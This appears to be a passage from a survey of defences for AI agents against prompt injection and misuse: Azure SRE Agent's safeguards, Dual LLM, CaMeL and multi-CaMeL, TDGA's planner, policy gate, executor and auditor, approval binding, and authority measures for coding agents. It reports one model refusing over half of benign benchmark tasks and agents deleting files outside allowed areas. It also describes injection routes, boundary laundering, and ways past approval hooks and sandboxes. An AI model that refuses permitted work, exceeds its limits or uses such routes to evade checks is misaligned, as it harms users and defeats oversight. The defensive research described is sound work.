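A newer version of the agent comes closer to a true intersection of the agent's permissions and the caller's. In November 2026 Microsoft announced a preview for Azure Container Apps, its service for running applications, in which the agent uses the caller's identity and sees only what the caller is allowed to see. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, the agent can't change anything, and the system deletes its isolated environment when the session ends. The same announcements also gave the main product access to Amazon's and Google's clouds and let it work with other teams' agents,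 so a company that uses these features has more permissions to manage.

### Evidence without failure rates

Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft, which makes and sells the agent. The four failures are believable because Microsoft had little reason to invent embarrassing ones. But it chose which failures to publish, and it gives no failure rates from before or after the redesign. In November 2025 Microsoft claimed that the agent had saved its product teams more than 20,000 engineering hours. It has published no comparable figure for harmful actions, near misses or blocked requests, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer helps.

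Microsoft admits that it still finds gaps. In one, which it recently closed, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different route that skipped the hooks, which are checks that run before or after a tool call. In another, an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after a customer had approved it, and the protocol connecting them couldn't detect the change. Agents that start other agents could create a further gap, but Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes a sensible safeguard. The second agent inherits the general checks on tool calls, and the system blocks any command that a check would have referred to a person, because the second agent can't stop to ask one.

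Public vulnerability records add some outside evidence. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reported that someone without valid authentication could obtain information through the agent's gateway. The flaw was rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, and CISA recorded no exploitation at the time. In August, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed a more serious flaw, rated 9.9, in *CVE-2026-62830* (2026). A missing authorisation check let someone with legitimate access gain further privileges.

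The fourth layer should prevent failures like the August flaw, although the entry doesn't identify the faulty component. As with Meta and ServiceNow, the weakness was in ordinary software around the agent. Moving the limits out of the agent's reach protects them from the agent, but the code that enforces them can still contain mistakes.

The virtual machine, the handles and the role limits restrict how far a hijacked or mistaken agent can reach, but they don't check whether a permitted restart is a good idea. Microsoft currently relies on its approval rule for that, and it hasn't finished the guard intended for the same purpose.

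### The argument against adding approval gates

Microsoft argues that the platform with the most approval gates isn't the safest. Part of its reasoning is that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, and an engineer who must approve every meaningful step is still running the system by hand. This explains why customers would want fewer approval prompts, but it doesn't show that fewer prompts are safer.

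The stronger part is that a gate may not cover everything the agent does. If a person approves only the plan, the agent may change it after the next tool call. If a gate guards one tool, the agent may reach the same result with another. Microsoft's own failures support this. The approval policy never intercepted the route the deallocation took, and the researcher who completed the GitHub login was a human checkpoint and let the agent through. More prompts on the routes already covered would not have helped in either case.

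But a gate at the deallocation, with an approver who could see that two checks were missing, probably would have. So the failures are a reason to put the gate where the change takes effect, whichever tool the agent uses, but they are little evidence of how many gates a system needs. Microsoft largely accepts this, and wants checks as close as possible to each change in production and human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

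Microsoft is also more cautious in practice than in its argument. Until the guard is ready, its rule in production is still to send every change to a person.

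## Dual LLM and CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

The model in Azure SRE Agent both reads log lines that strangers may have written and decides what to do about them. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting these jobs between two models. One chooses the actions but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

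### Two models and a controller

In this design, the privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools, such as one that sends email. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider could have written, and Willison assumes that an attacker may hijack it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools, stores each result under a name, and gives the privileged model only the name.

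Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarise the latest email from her colleague Julia and send the summary to the accountant whose address is in that email.

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, which the controller stores as $EMAIL.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $EMAIL. The quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as $SUMMARY.
3. The privileged model asks for the accountant's address. The quarantined model finds one in $EMAIL, and the controller stores it as $ADDRESS.
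4. The privileged model asks the controller to send $SUMMARY to $ADDRESS. Only now does the controller replace the names with the text.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's messages, the quarantined model has no tool to delete them, and the privileged model never reads the instruction. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model.

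Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The design also has a flaw that he didn't notice at the time. Suppose Julia's email quotes an older message from a stranger, who hid a line in it saying the accountant's address has changed. The quarantined model returns the stranger's address, and the controller sends the summary there. The assistant still takes the four steps it planned, but the attacker has chosen one of the values it uses.

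### CaMeL: a program, an interpreter and a policy

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper, and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts the criticism and explains how the system works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the accountant's summary, it might look like this:

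```
email = get_last_email()
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this email", email)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", email)
send_email(recipient=address, body=summary)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with its source. Both `summary` and `address` came from `email`, so they count as untrusted too. The labels also record who may read each value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

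A policy for sending email might accept only recipients the user has marked as trusted. If the address in the example isn't one of them, CaMeL can ask the user before sending. CaMeL tracks that the address came from an email but can't check whether it is correct, so it would also ask about the accountant's real address if the user hadn't marked it as trusted. Even if the address is trusted, the stranger could still alter the summary, perhaps to tell the accountant to pay a false invoice.

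Somebody also has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Policies that are too strict bring back the problem of users approving nearly every prompt. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he struggles with such policies himself. He still considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen, because it doesn't rely on another model to spot attacks. He thinks a detector that catches 99% of attacks isn't good enough, since attackers will look for the other 1%.

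*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's record-keeping. Suppose a program marks an invoice as "safe" and changes the mark only if the quarantined model finds a warning in the email. If the sender leaves out the warning, the program skips the line that changes the mark. The mark now depends on what a stranger wrote, but CaMeL still labels it as trusted. The paper adds that there is no mathematical proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound. CaMeL's designers call such a proof a "crucial direction" for further work.

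### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Agents that are each protected by CaMeL can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, showed this with a system of three agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). An orchestrator took the user's request and could call on a database agent and a notification agent, which sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address.

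The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans and ignored the instruction. But the orchestrator then pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated its caller as a trusted user, so its privileged model read the whole request, including the hidden instruction, and wrote a program that sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

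They prove that, if agents can pass tool results into later calls, the weakness exists in any tree of two or more agents where one has a tool that returns untrusted text. If that agent can call another agent, it can put the text in the instructions it sends. If another agent calls it, it can return the text to the caller, which may include the text in its next instruction to that agent. In either case, untrusted text can change what an agent plans to do.

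The solution, multi-CaMeL, splits the hand-off into a message and a set of named values. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the message but sees only the names of the values. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator has to pass the summary as a value. This hand-off serves the same purpose as the hosting company's five-field form, but can also carry long texts safely because the privileged model doesn't read them.

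### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Attackers hide instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues made a multi-agent version of the benchmark by dividing each set of tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They tested five models on the ordinary tasks and on 949 task-attack combinations.

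| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

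Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all.

The older models completed far fewer tasks with CaMeL. GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many as it did without it, and multi-CaMeL cut the remainder by about a third. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss from multi-CaMeL as generally modest, which is fair for Claude Fable 5 but not for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even when they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

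CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by 13 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, so developers can't use these results to judge how much security they would gain in return for the lost tasks. The model may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model they tried.

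*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL on the original, single-agent AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, and CaMeL is sensitive to its set-up. For example, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model writes code to handle the output before seeing any.

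Both tests support the claim that CaMeL stops AgentDojo's attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of theirs without security policies, so nothing in their system would have caught the changed address in Julia's email. Almost no attacks succeeded anyway, probably because the benchmark's attackers were trying to add actions, which a fixed program prevents, rather than alter values.

One of the paper's published runs shows the remaining risk. The user asked the agents to look at two people's websites, invite one of them, Dora, to Slack, and send both of them feedback. Dora's site contained a planted instruction, which multi-CaMeL blocked. The system then took an email address from the same page and invited its owner to the company's Slack. The attacker could have planted their own address instead. The orchestrator also praised Dora's "clean design" in a message it had written without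 reading the site. The paper still describes the task as completed, so its completion rates may be too high.

### Plans that cannot react

Most of the failures happened because a CaMeL agent can only take steps that its program already includes, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and decide that it needs another step.

This separation can also make accidental errors harder to catch. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for a similar machine or period. The orchestrator had written its program before seeing the reply, so it might continue with the wrong data. A model that read the reply might have noticed the error. The equivalent in the hosting example would be the support agent entering the live database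 when the customer meant the test one. To prevent this, the privileged model would have to anticipate the mistake and include a check in its program.

Longer jobs make planning harder still. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and about 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. At each branch, the program takes one of several prepared routes, often depending on something it has just read. Untrusted text can't add a route, but it can influence which one the program takes, so a plan with more branches gives an attacker more chances to influence what the agent does.

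AgentDojo may also understate how much defences reduce an agent's ability to complete its tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks meant to be less predictable. When attacks were present, most of the GPT-4o agents with defences completed over half of the AgentDojo tasks. On the new tasks, they completed far fewer than GPT-4o with no defence, which completed around half.

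*CaMeLoT* describes an extension of CaMeL that checks the whole plan before it runs. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, a security team's agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it might detect the missing approval only after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every route it could take, and a separate tool checks each route against the rules. If a route breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and rewrites the plan.

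The hosting company could use the same notation to require a backup before every restore:

**A**[¬restore **U** copy_saved]

Here **A** means "on every route", ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until", so the program may not restore anything until it has saved a copy. This rule would catch an honest planning mistake as well as a malicious plan. But CaMeLoT has to simplify loops to check them, so it may reject some safe plans.

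### Six patterns and the limits of a general-purpose agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025) places Dual LLM and CaMeL among six ways to build an agent that can resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could cause harm.

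| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
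| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the data, and a privileged model handles the results by name | Change the values behind the names |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The privileged model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change values, where no policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before a model writes the reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

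These patterns work by limiting what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents, which have powerful tools and take on any task, are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defences depend on current language models. Better training and attack detection would probably help, but an attacker could still find an attack that works. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

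This is a judgement, not a proof, and three of the people who made it also designed CaMeL. CaMeL doesn't contradict it, because CaMeL gets its guarantees by giving up some of what makes an agent general-purpose, namely the freedom to choose the next step after seeing the last result. The 2026 tests suggest that stronger models lose less by this, because they write better plans. But an engineer investigating an outage often has to read the log before she knows what to look at next, and an agent doing the same job will have the same problem.

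### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a simpler split on OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that the Cline attacker installed on users' machines. The reader agent opened emails and could only save a summary. The actor agent could send email but saw only the summary.

Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They started with 22,899 different attacks that had worked in the challenge's first phase, and tested the defences with the 649 (2.83%) that also worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. In some versions, the summary was a structured form with fields for the sender, subject, main points and requested actions.

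| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 649 (100%) |
| One agent, structured summary | 92 (14.18%) |
| Reader and actor, ordinary summary | 2 (0.31%) |
| Reader and actor, structured summary | 0 |

The split clearly helped more than the structured form. However, the first row is 100% only because of how Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so some of these attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to show that the form improves on the split.

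Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, call the split a hard constraint that holds however the model behaves, but this is true only of the reader, which has no tool for sending email. The actor has that tool, and it read the structured summaries, 63.7% of which still contained material from the attack. The defence therefore partly depended on the actor not following what it read. In Willison's design, the privileged model would have seen only the name of the summary.

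The test also didn't measure whether the two agents could do useful work. The assistant's job was to summarise emails or answer questions about them, so an actor that never sent any email would have had a perfect score. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't try attacks designed to survive being summarised. Their result is good evidence that splitting the agent stops existing attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about the split.

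### When the user is not trusted

Willison's design assumes that the user can be fully trusted, and CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request. This makes sense for an email assistant because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, it has the same access as its user, who gains nothing by attacking it. But a member of the public may gain a lot by attacking a company's agent. In one of their examples, a restaurant customer books a table and asks the agent to list other customers' allergies.

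Suppose the hosting company gave its customers' messages directly to CaMeL's privileged model, along with the tools for restoring databases. If a customer asked for a rival's database, the model might write a program that restores it for her. She would not need hidden text to change the plan, because the model would base the plan on her own request. Only a policy on the restore tool, such as the ownership check in the company's policy gate, would stop her.

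For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend other patterns. The system can limit the agent to a list of approved requests and, for the length of the session, to that customer's data. It can also use context minimisation. If a customer asks for a car's price and adds an instruction to give him a large discount, the system can turn his message into a database search and delete the message before a model writes the reply. A booking agent should have no more access than the customer, and a quarantined model should read the hotel descriptions, which may contain instructions from someone else.

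The hosting company can still use the idea behind Dual LLM by treating the customer's message as untrusted data. The company supplies the plan, the support agent replaces the quarantined model, and the form carries only the values the plan needs, as with OpenSSH's monitor and GitHub's separate write job. The customer can still influence those values, so the policy gate has to check them.

ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a product built in roughly this way. Its agents handle people's requests for access to company systems. Someone might write that a request is critical and needs immediate approval. A quarantined agent reads the message and usually converts it into a choice from a fixed list. A privileged agent then approves, denies or reassigns the request without seeing the original words. Each privileged agent has its own identity, so a company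 can review or revoke its access as it would an employee's.

ConductorOne says that even a fully compromised quarantined agent "has nowhere to go", because it has no tool for approving access. That overlooks the problem of the changed address. If the list included an option such as "manager has agreed", a misled agent could choose it, and the privileged agent might grant access on that basis. It would be safer to look up the manager's approval in the company's own records. ConductorOne also sometimes passes on a written summary, which could also carry hostile text. ConductorOne sells the product and its account includes no test results, so the account shows that the design is practical to build but not how well it resists attack.

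## A test of four separated roles: planner, policy gate, executor and auditor

CaMeL and related patterns limit what a model can read before it chooses an action. In September 2026 an independent researcher published a test of TDGA, a system that controls what happens after the model has chosen. TDGA is designed for cases where an attacker may already have hijacked the model, so it puts four roles between the model and the operating system. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate decides whether to allow them, an executor runs them and an auditor checks the records. None of these roles deals with the public, so the test is about dividing the work of an infrastructure agent. A company could use such a system behind a separate support agent.

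### One action, from planner to auditor

Suppose the hosting company's operations agent needs to free disk space by running a script that deletes old log files. In TDGA, this agent is the planner. It saves the script and submits a structured request, which names an operation from a fixed list, gives full file paths and supplies arguments of predefined types. The gate can check each field without working out what a line of commands would do. TDGA also accepts ordinary commands as text, but these are harder to judge because the same command can be written in many ways.

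The gate checks the request against a policy of 17 rules. It can allow the action, deny it or ask a person, and it treats silence as a refusal. If it allows the script, it records the script's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one byte does.

Before running the script, the executor recalculates the hash and checks that it still matches and that the approval is unused. It records the approval as used. While the script runs, an operating-system sandbox limits which files it can change.

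Every step adds an entry to a ledger that the planner can't edit. The auditor reads the ledger and reports anything left unresolved, but it can't approve or block actions, so it can only discover a bad deletion afterwards. It also depends on the ledger being complete. In one test, eight programs wrote to the ledger at once and 31% of the records disappeared. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

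### The 313 cases

The researcher wrote the test cases before evaluating any version of the system:

| Group | Cases | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 54 | Whether the system lets the agent do its job |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Whether it stops them |
| Bypass attempts | 122 | Whether it stops dangerous operations in disguise |
| Tampering with approvals | 31 | Whether it notices altered files and forged or reused approvals |
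| Faults | 32 | Whether it refuses to act when a part is missing or broken |

The test used eight variants of the system, from one that ran everything to the version in use. The table leaves out two intermediate variants. The attack success rate covers only the 117 bypass attempts that could run.

| Variant | Normal tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 100% | 98.3% |
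| Rules applied to the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| Structured requests only | 100% | 22.2% (of only 18 attempts) |
| All four roles | 100% | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with the hash checked before running | 100% | 30.8% |
| As deployed, with the sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |

An attack counts as a success if the system permits it. A request for human approval also counts as permission, because the test pessimistically assumes that a hijacked agent would approve its own request.

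Of the 117 attempts, 115 succeeded under direct execution and nine against the deployed version. Simple rules on command text stopped 64 of them, the full four-role system stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more. So most of the improvement came from the rules and the sandbox. No variant gave a single agent all the same checks, so the test can't show how much dividing the roles contributed. The researcher warns against crediting the sandbox's share to the architecture.

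The 7.7% also leaves out the openly dangerous operations, on which the deployed version appears to have done worse. The results list a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which would match 17 of the 74 cases in that group. Some of these may be requests that the gate correctly sent to a person, since the scoring counts those as permitted.

The deployed version initially seemed to deny 11 of the 54 normal tasks. On review, the researcher found that five of these only read files and that the real sandbox would have allowed them. The deployed version wrongly denied the other six, or 11.1% of the normal tasks, because the gate allowed temporary files outside the working folder but the sandbox blocked them. A company could probably avoid this by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of writable folders.

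These sandbox results come from a behavioural model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would do. To check the model, the researcher ran 94 of the bypass attempts against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. This is close to the predicted 7.7%, but none of the five successes the model had predicted among the 94 matched the five that occurred. The model is therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work. In one of the real successes, the agent silently deleted a file outside the area it was allowed to change.

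A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. The researcher ran 88 attempts both with and without the sandbox. It stopped 45 that took effect without it, and no attempt worked only with the sandbox on. During an earlier run without the sandbox, two attempts reached the researcher's live system and deleted a protected file.

### Telling a model to ask first

A simpler approach is to tell the model to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. The researcher gave this instruction to three models and asked each to judge 150 of the cases five times. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59 bypass attempts in the sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

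This comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because the scoring counted a request for approval as permission even though the models had been told to ask. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but nearly a third of its answers across all the cases were requests for approval. The results show what could happen if an agent can approve its own requests, not that the models would have run nearly all these attacks without asking.

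The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they gave the same answer in all five repetitions in only 49% to 71% of cases. A gate with fixed rules can still be wrong, but it returns the same verdict for the same request every time.

### A file changed after approval

TDGA has a hash check and single-use approvals because earlier versions failed without them. In the first failure, the gate approved a request that pointed to a file, the agent then changed the file, and the executor ran the new contents under the old approval. The researcher tried seven variations of this, and two deleted a decoy file. With the hash check, none of the seven ran. In the wider benchmark, the system blocked 61.3% of tampering cases without the check and 90.3% with it.

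*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) classifies this kind of flaw as "time-of-check to time-of-use", in which an agent checks something, such as a file's contents, and acts on it after it has changed. The flaw also occurs in released products. Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136* describes how Cursor asked users to approve a configuration file once and never checked it again, even if the commands in it changed.

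Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten runtimes, the programs that run agents. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight of them, and in four of those the action could change after approval. They compare this with European rules for online payments, which tie a payer's authentication code to a particular amount and payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

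A hash guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, but not that the approver understood it. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss. The agent has been hijacked, and it adds a hidden copy to an attacker and leaves this out of the description it shows her. If she approves, the hash of the full email would still match. Kodathala and colleagues therefore use a program outside the agent's control to generate the approval screen from the action itself, so that it lists every recipient.

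*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that applies the same principle to files that tell a computer how to build software. An agent can edit such a file, but only a person can approve it. The system stores a hash of the file and the scripts it calls, and any edit withdraws the approval. The rule is that no party both writes the code and runs it. Unlike TDGA's approvals, these can be reused until the file changes. Reuse makes sense for a build that engineers run many times a day, but would be risky for a payment or a database restore.

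### An approval used twice

The second failure was that an approval could be used more than once. In an earlier version, a separate process marked each approval as used. If this failed, nobody noticed and the approval remained valid. The test results looked normal because the first use was legitimate, and the researcher found the flaw only by trying to reuse an approval. The executor now records the use itself.

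Single-use approvals don't guarantee that an action happens only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The agent receives a single-use token and sends the money, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent treats the transfer as failed and requests another token, and a system that records only which tokens have been spent will issue one. The agent then sends the money again, so the user pays $1,000 even though the agent used each token only once.

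The same mistake could hurt the shop owner even if nobody attacks the system and every approval is valid. Suppose the operations agent restores her database but never receives confirmation. An hour later, it gets a new approval and restores the same backup again, erasing the orders that have come in since the first restore.

Xu and colleagues' solution, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of what the user authorised. The record can be written as

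*α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*)

where *σ* is the exact action and its target, *e* is the user's confirmation and *b* is the number of times the action may happen. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record, not a new permission. Each attempt also carries a fixed key, so that the bank can recognise a retry and return the original result. If the bank ignores the key, CapLease can limit how often it lets an action start, but can't guarantee that the money moves only once.

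In tests of CapLease, agents from three model families ran 10,152 times with uncertain outcomes, such as lost replies, and frequently repeated the same action. CapLease prevented the duplicates, but so did an ordinary server that kept the same records. The protection therefore comes from recording the authorisation, and companies may not need a new kind of token. TDGA, as described, records only which approvals the executor has used, so a second request for the same deletion would probably get a new approval.

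### What the experiment leaves untested

One person designed TDGA, wrote the benchmark and decided which denials were mistakes, all on a single Windows computer. The preprint includes the test cases and raw results, so others should be able to repeat the work, but no independent replication has appeared.

No people approved or rejected requests in the experiment, although TDGA relies on a person whenever the gate is unsure, and Microsoft's production rule for Azure SRE Agent relies on one for every change. A person might agree to give the agent access outside the sandbox, and the researcher didn't test how often that would happen.

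The attacker in the experiment controls only the planner. The researcher didn't test several agents working together, or an attacker who also controls the executor. Separating the four roles forces an attacker to take over several of them only if a harmful action requires more than one.

### Counting who must act together

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how many parties must act together to cause a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. For each outcome on a list, the researchers identify the groups of people and agents that can cause it, and keep only the groups that need every member to do so. The size of the smallest such group is the number of parties required.

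Take a single outcome in the hosting example, restoring the shop owner's database, and three ways to organise it:

| Design | Groups that can restore it | Parties that must act together | Authority score of each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operations agent | The agent | 1 | Agent 1 |
| Two operations agents with the same powers | Either agent | 1 | Each agent 1 |
| One operations agent and an engineer who must approve | The agent and the engineer together | 2 | Agent ½, engineer ½ |

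The second design has more agents than the first but no more protection, because either agent can restore the database alone. An attacker has two agents to try, and a mistake by either is enough to lose the orders. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. The third design is authority separation, because neither the agent nor the engineer can restore the database without the other.

The authority score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group in which a party is needed. Adding a copy leaves the first agent's score at 1, while requiring an engineer cuts it to ½. For a list of *n* outcomes, a party *p* has the average score

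*a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*)

where *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest group for outcome *x* in which *p* is needed. If *p* isn't needed in any group, that outcome adds nothing.

By this measure, separating a support agent from an operations agent doesn't necessarily divide authority. If the operations agent has full control of the servers, it can restore a database even if the support agent hasn't sent a form. The support agent is needed only if the servers reject any restore without a form that only the support agent can submit.

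TDGA's four roles may not count as four parties. Chen and colleagues count people and models as parties, but TDGA's gate and executor are programs. If the gate allows an action automatically, the planner is probably the only party needed. The gate still makes the system safer by ruling out dangerous actions, but it doesn't require a second decision-maker.

### Three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, using a list of 599 outcomes and 13 configurations. They inspected the source code and ran the operations in controlled environments. The table shows some of the results.

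| Configuration | Outcomes possible | Needing one party | Needing two | Needing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with approval by a user or a model | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 |
| Gemini, Default with a model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 |
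| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 |

Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to what Codex can do, far fewer than its name suggests. Mainly, it lets the agent produce 279 outcomes on its own that previously required approval. Its authority score rises from 0.764, which is (318 + 279/2)/599, to 1.

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files directly, but the agent can still run commands or hand the job to another agent, so it can produce the same outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the ability to run commands, which reduces the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

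The helper agents mostly duplicated the main agents' authority. A helper started by the main Codex agent has the same authority as its parent. OpenCode's Explore agent, which is meant to look around the code, can produce all 537 outcomes alone. A company might give its agents different names and jobs and still have several that can each delete the same database.

Gemini's optional model reviewer divides authority because most actions can't go ahead without it. But a reviewer can also have powers of its own, as in Codex, where the model that approves actions could bring about 134 of the outcomes by itself.

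The researchers also found ways for an agent in both Codex and OpenCode to delete files without triggering the approval check. For files outside the project folder, Codex's sandbox still blocked the deletion, so the agent needed a reviewer. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so the agent could delete those files without a reviewer. This agrees with the TDGA results, where the sandbox caught many attacks that the gate had missed. Chen and colleagues reported the gaps to both projects on 25 September 2026, but neither had confirmed them when the paper appeared.

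These counts show what each configuration makes possible but don't measure how likely it is. Deleting a scratch file counts the same as reading a password file. The researchers may also have missed some routes, so the agents could do more, or need fewer parties, than the table shows.

A required second party also does not always provide a second judgement. The researchers supplied the approvals themselves and counted every reviewer as a full party, regardless of how carefully it would have checked, so an engineer who approves everything without reading it would still score ½.

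## Autonomy levels and human approval: what guidance asks and how reviewers perform

How much protection an engineer's approval adds, if any, depends on which requests reach her and how well she judges them. Researchers and governments have written a lot about which actions an agent should take alone. There is less evidence on how well people review the rest, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code.

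### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats this as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before each step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised in the background. The paper names its five levels after the user's role. The table applies them to an operations agent that an engineer has asked to fix a slow website.

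| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans the work, and the agent runs the checks she asks for |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her advice on its plan |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs her approval for something consequential, such as a restart |
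| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only read the log or switch it off |

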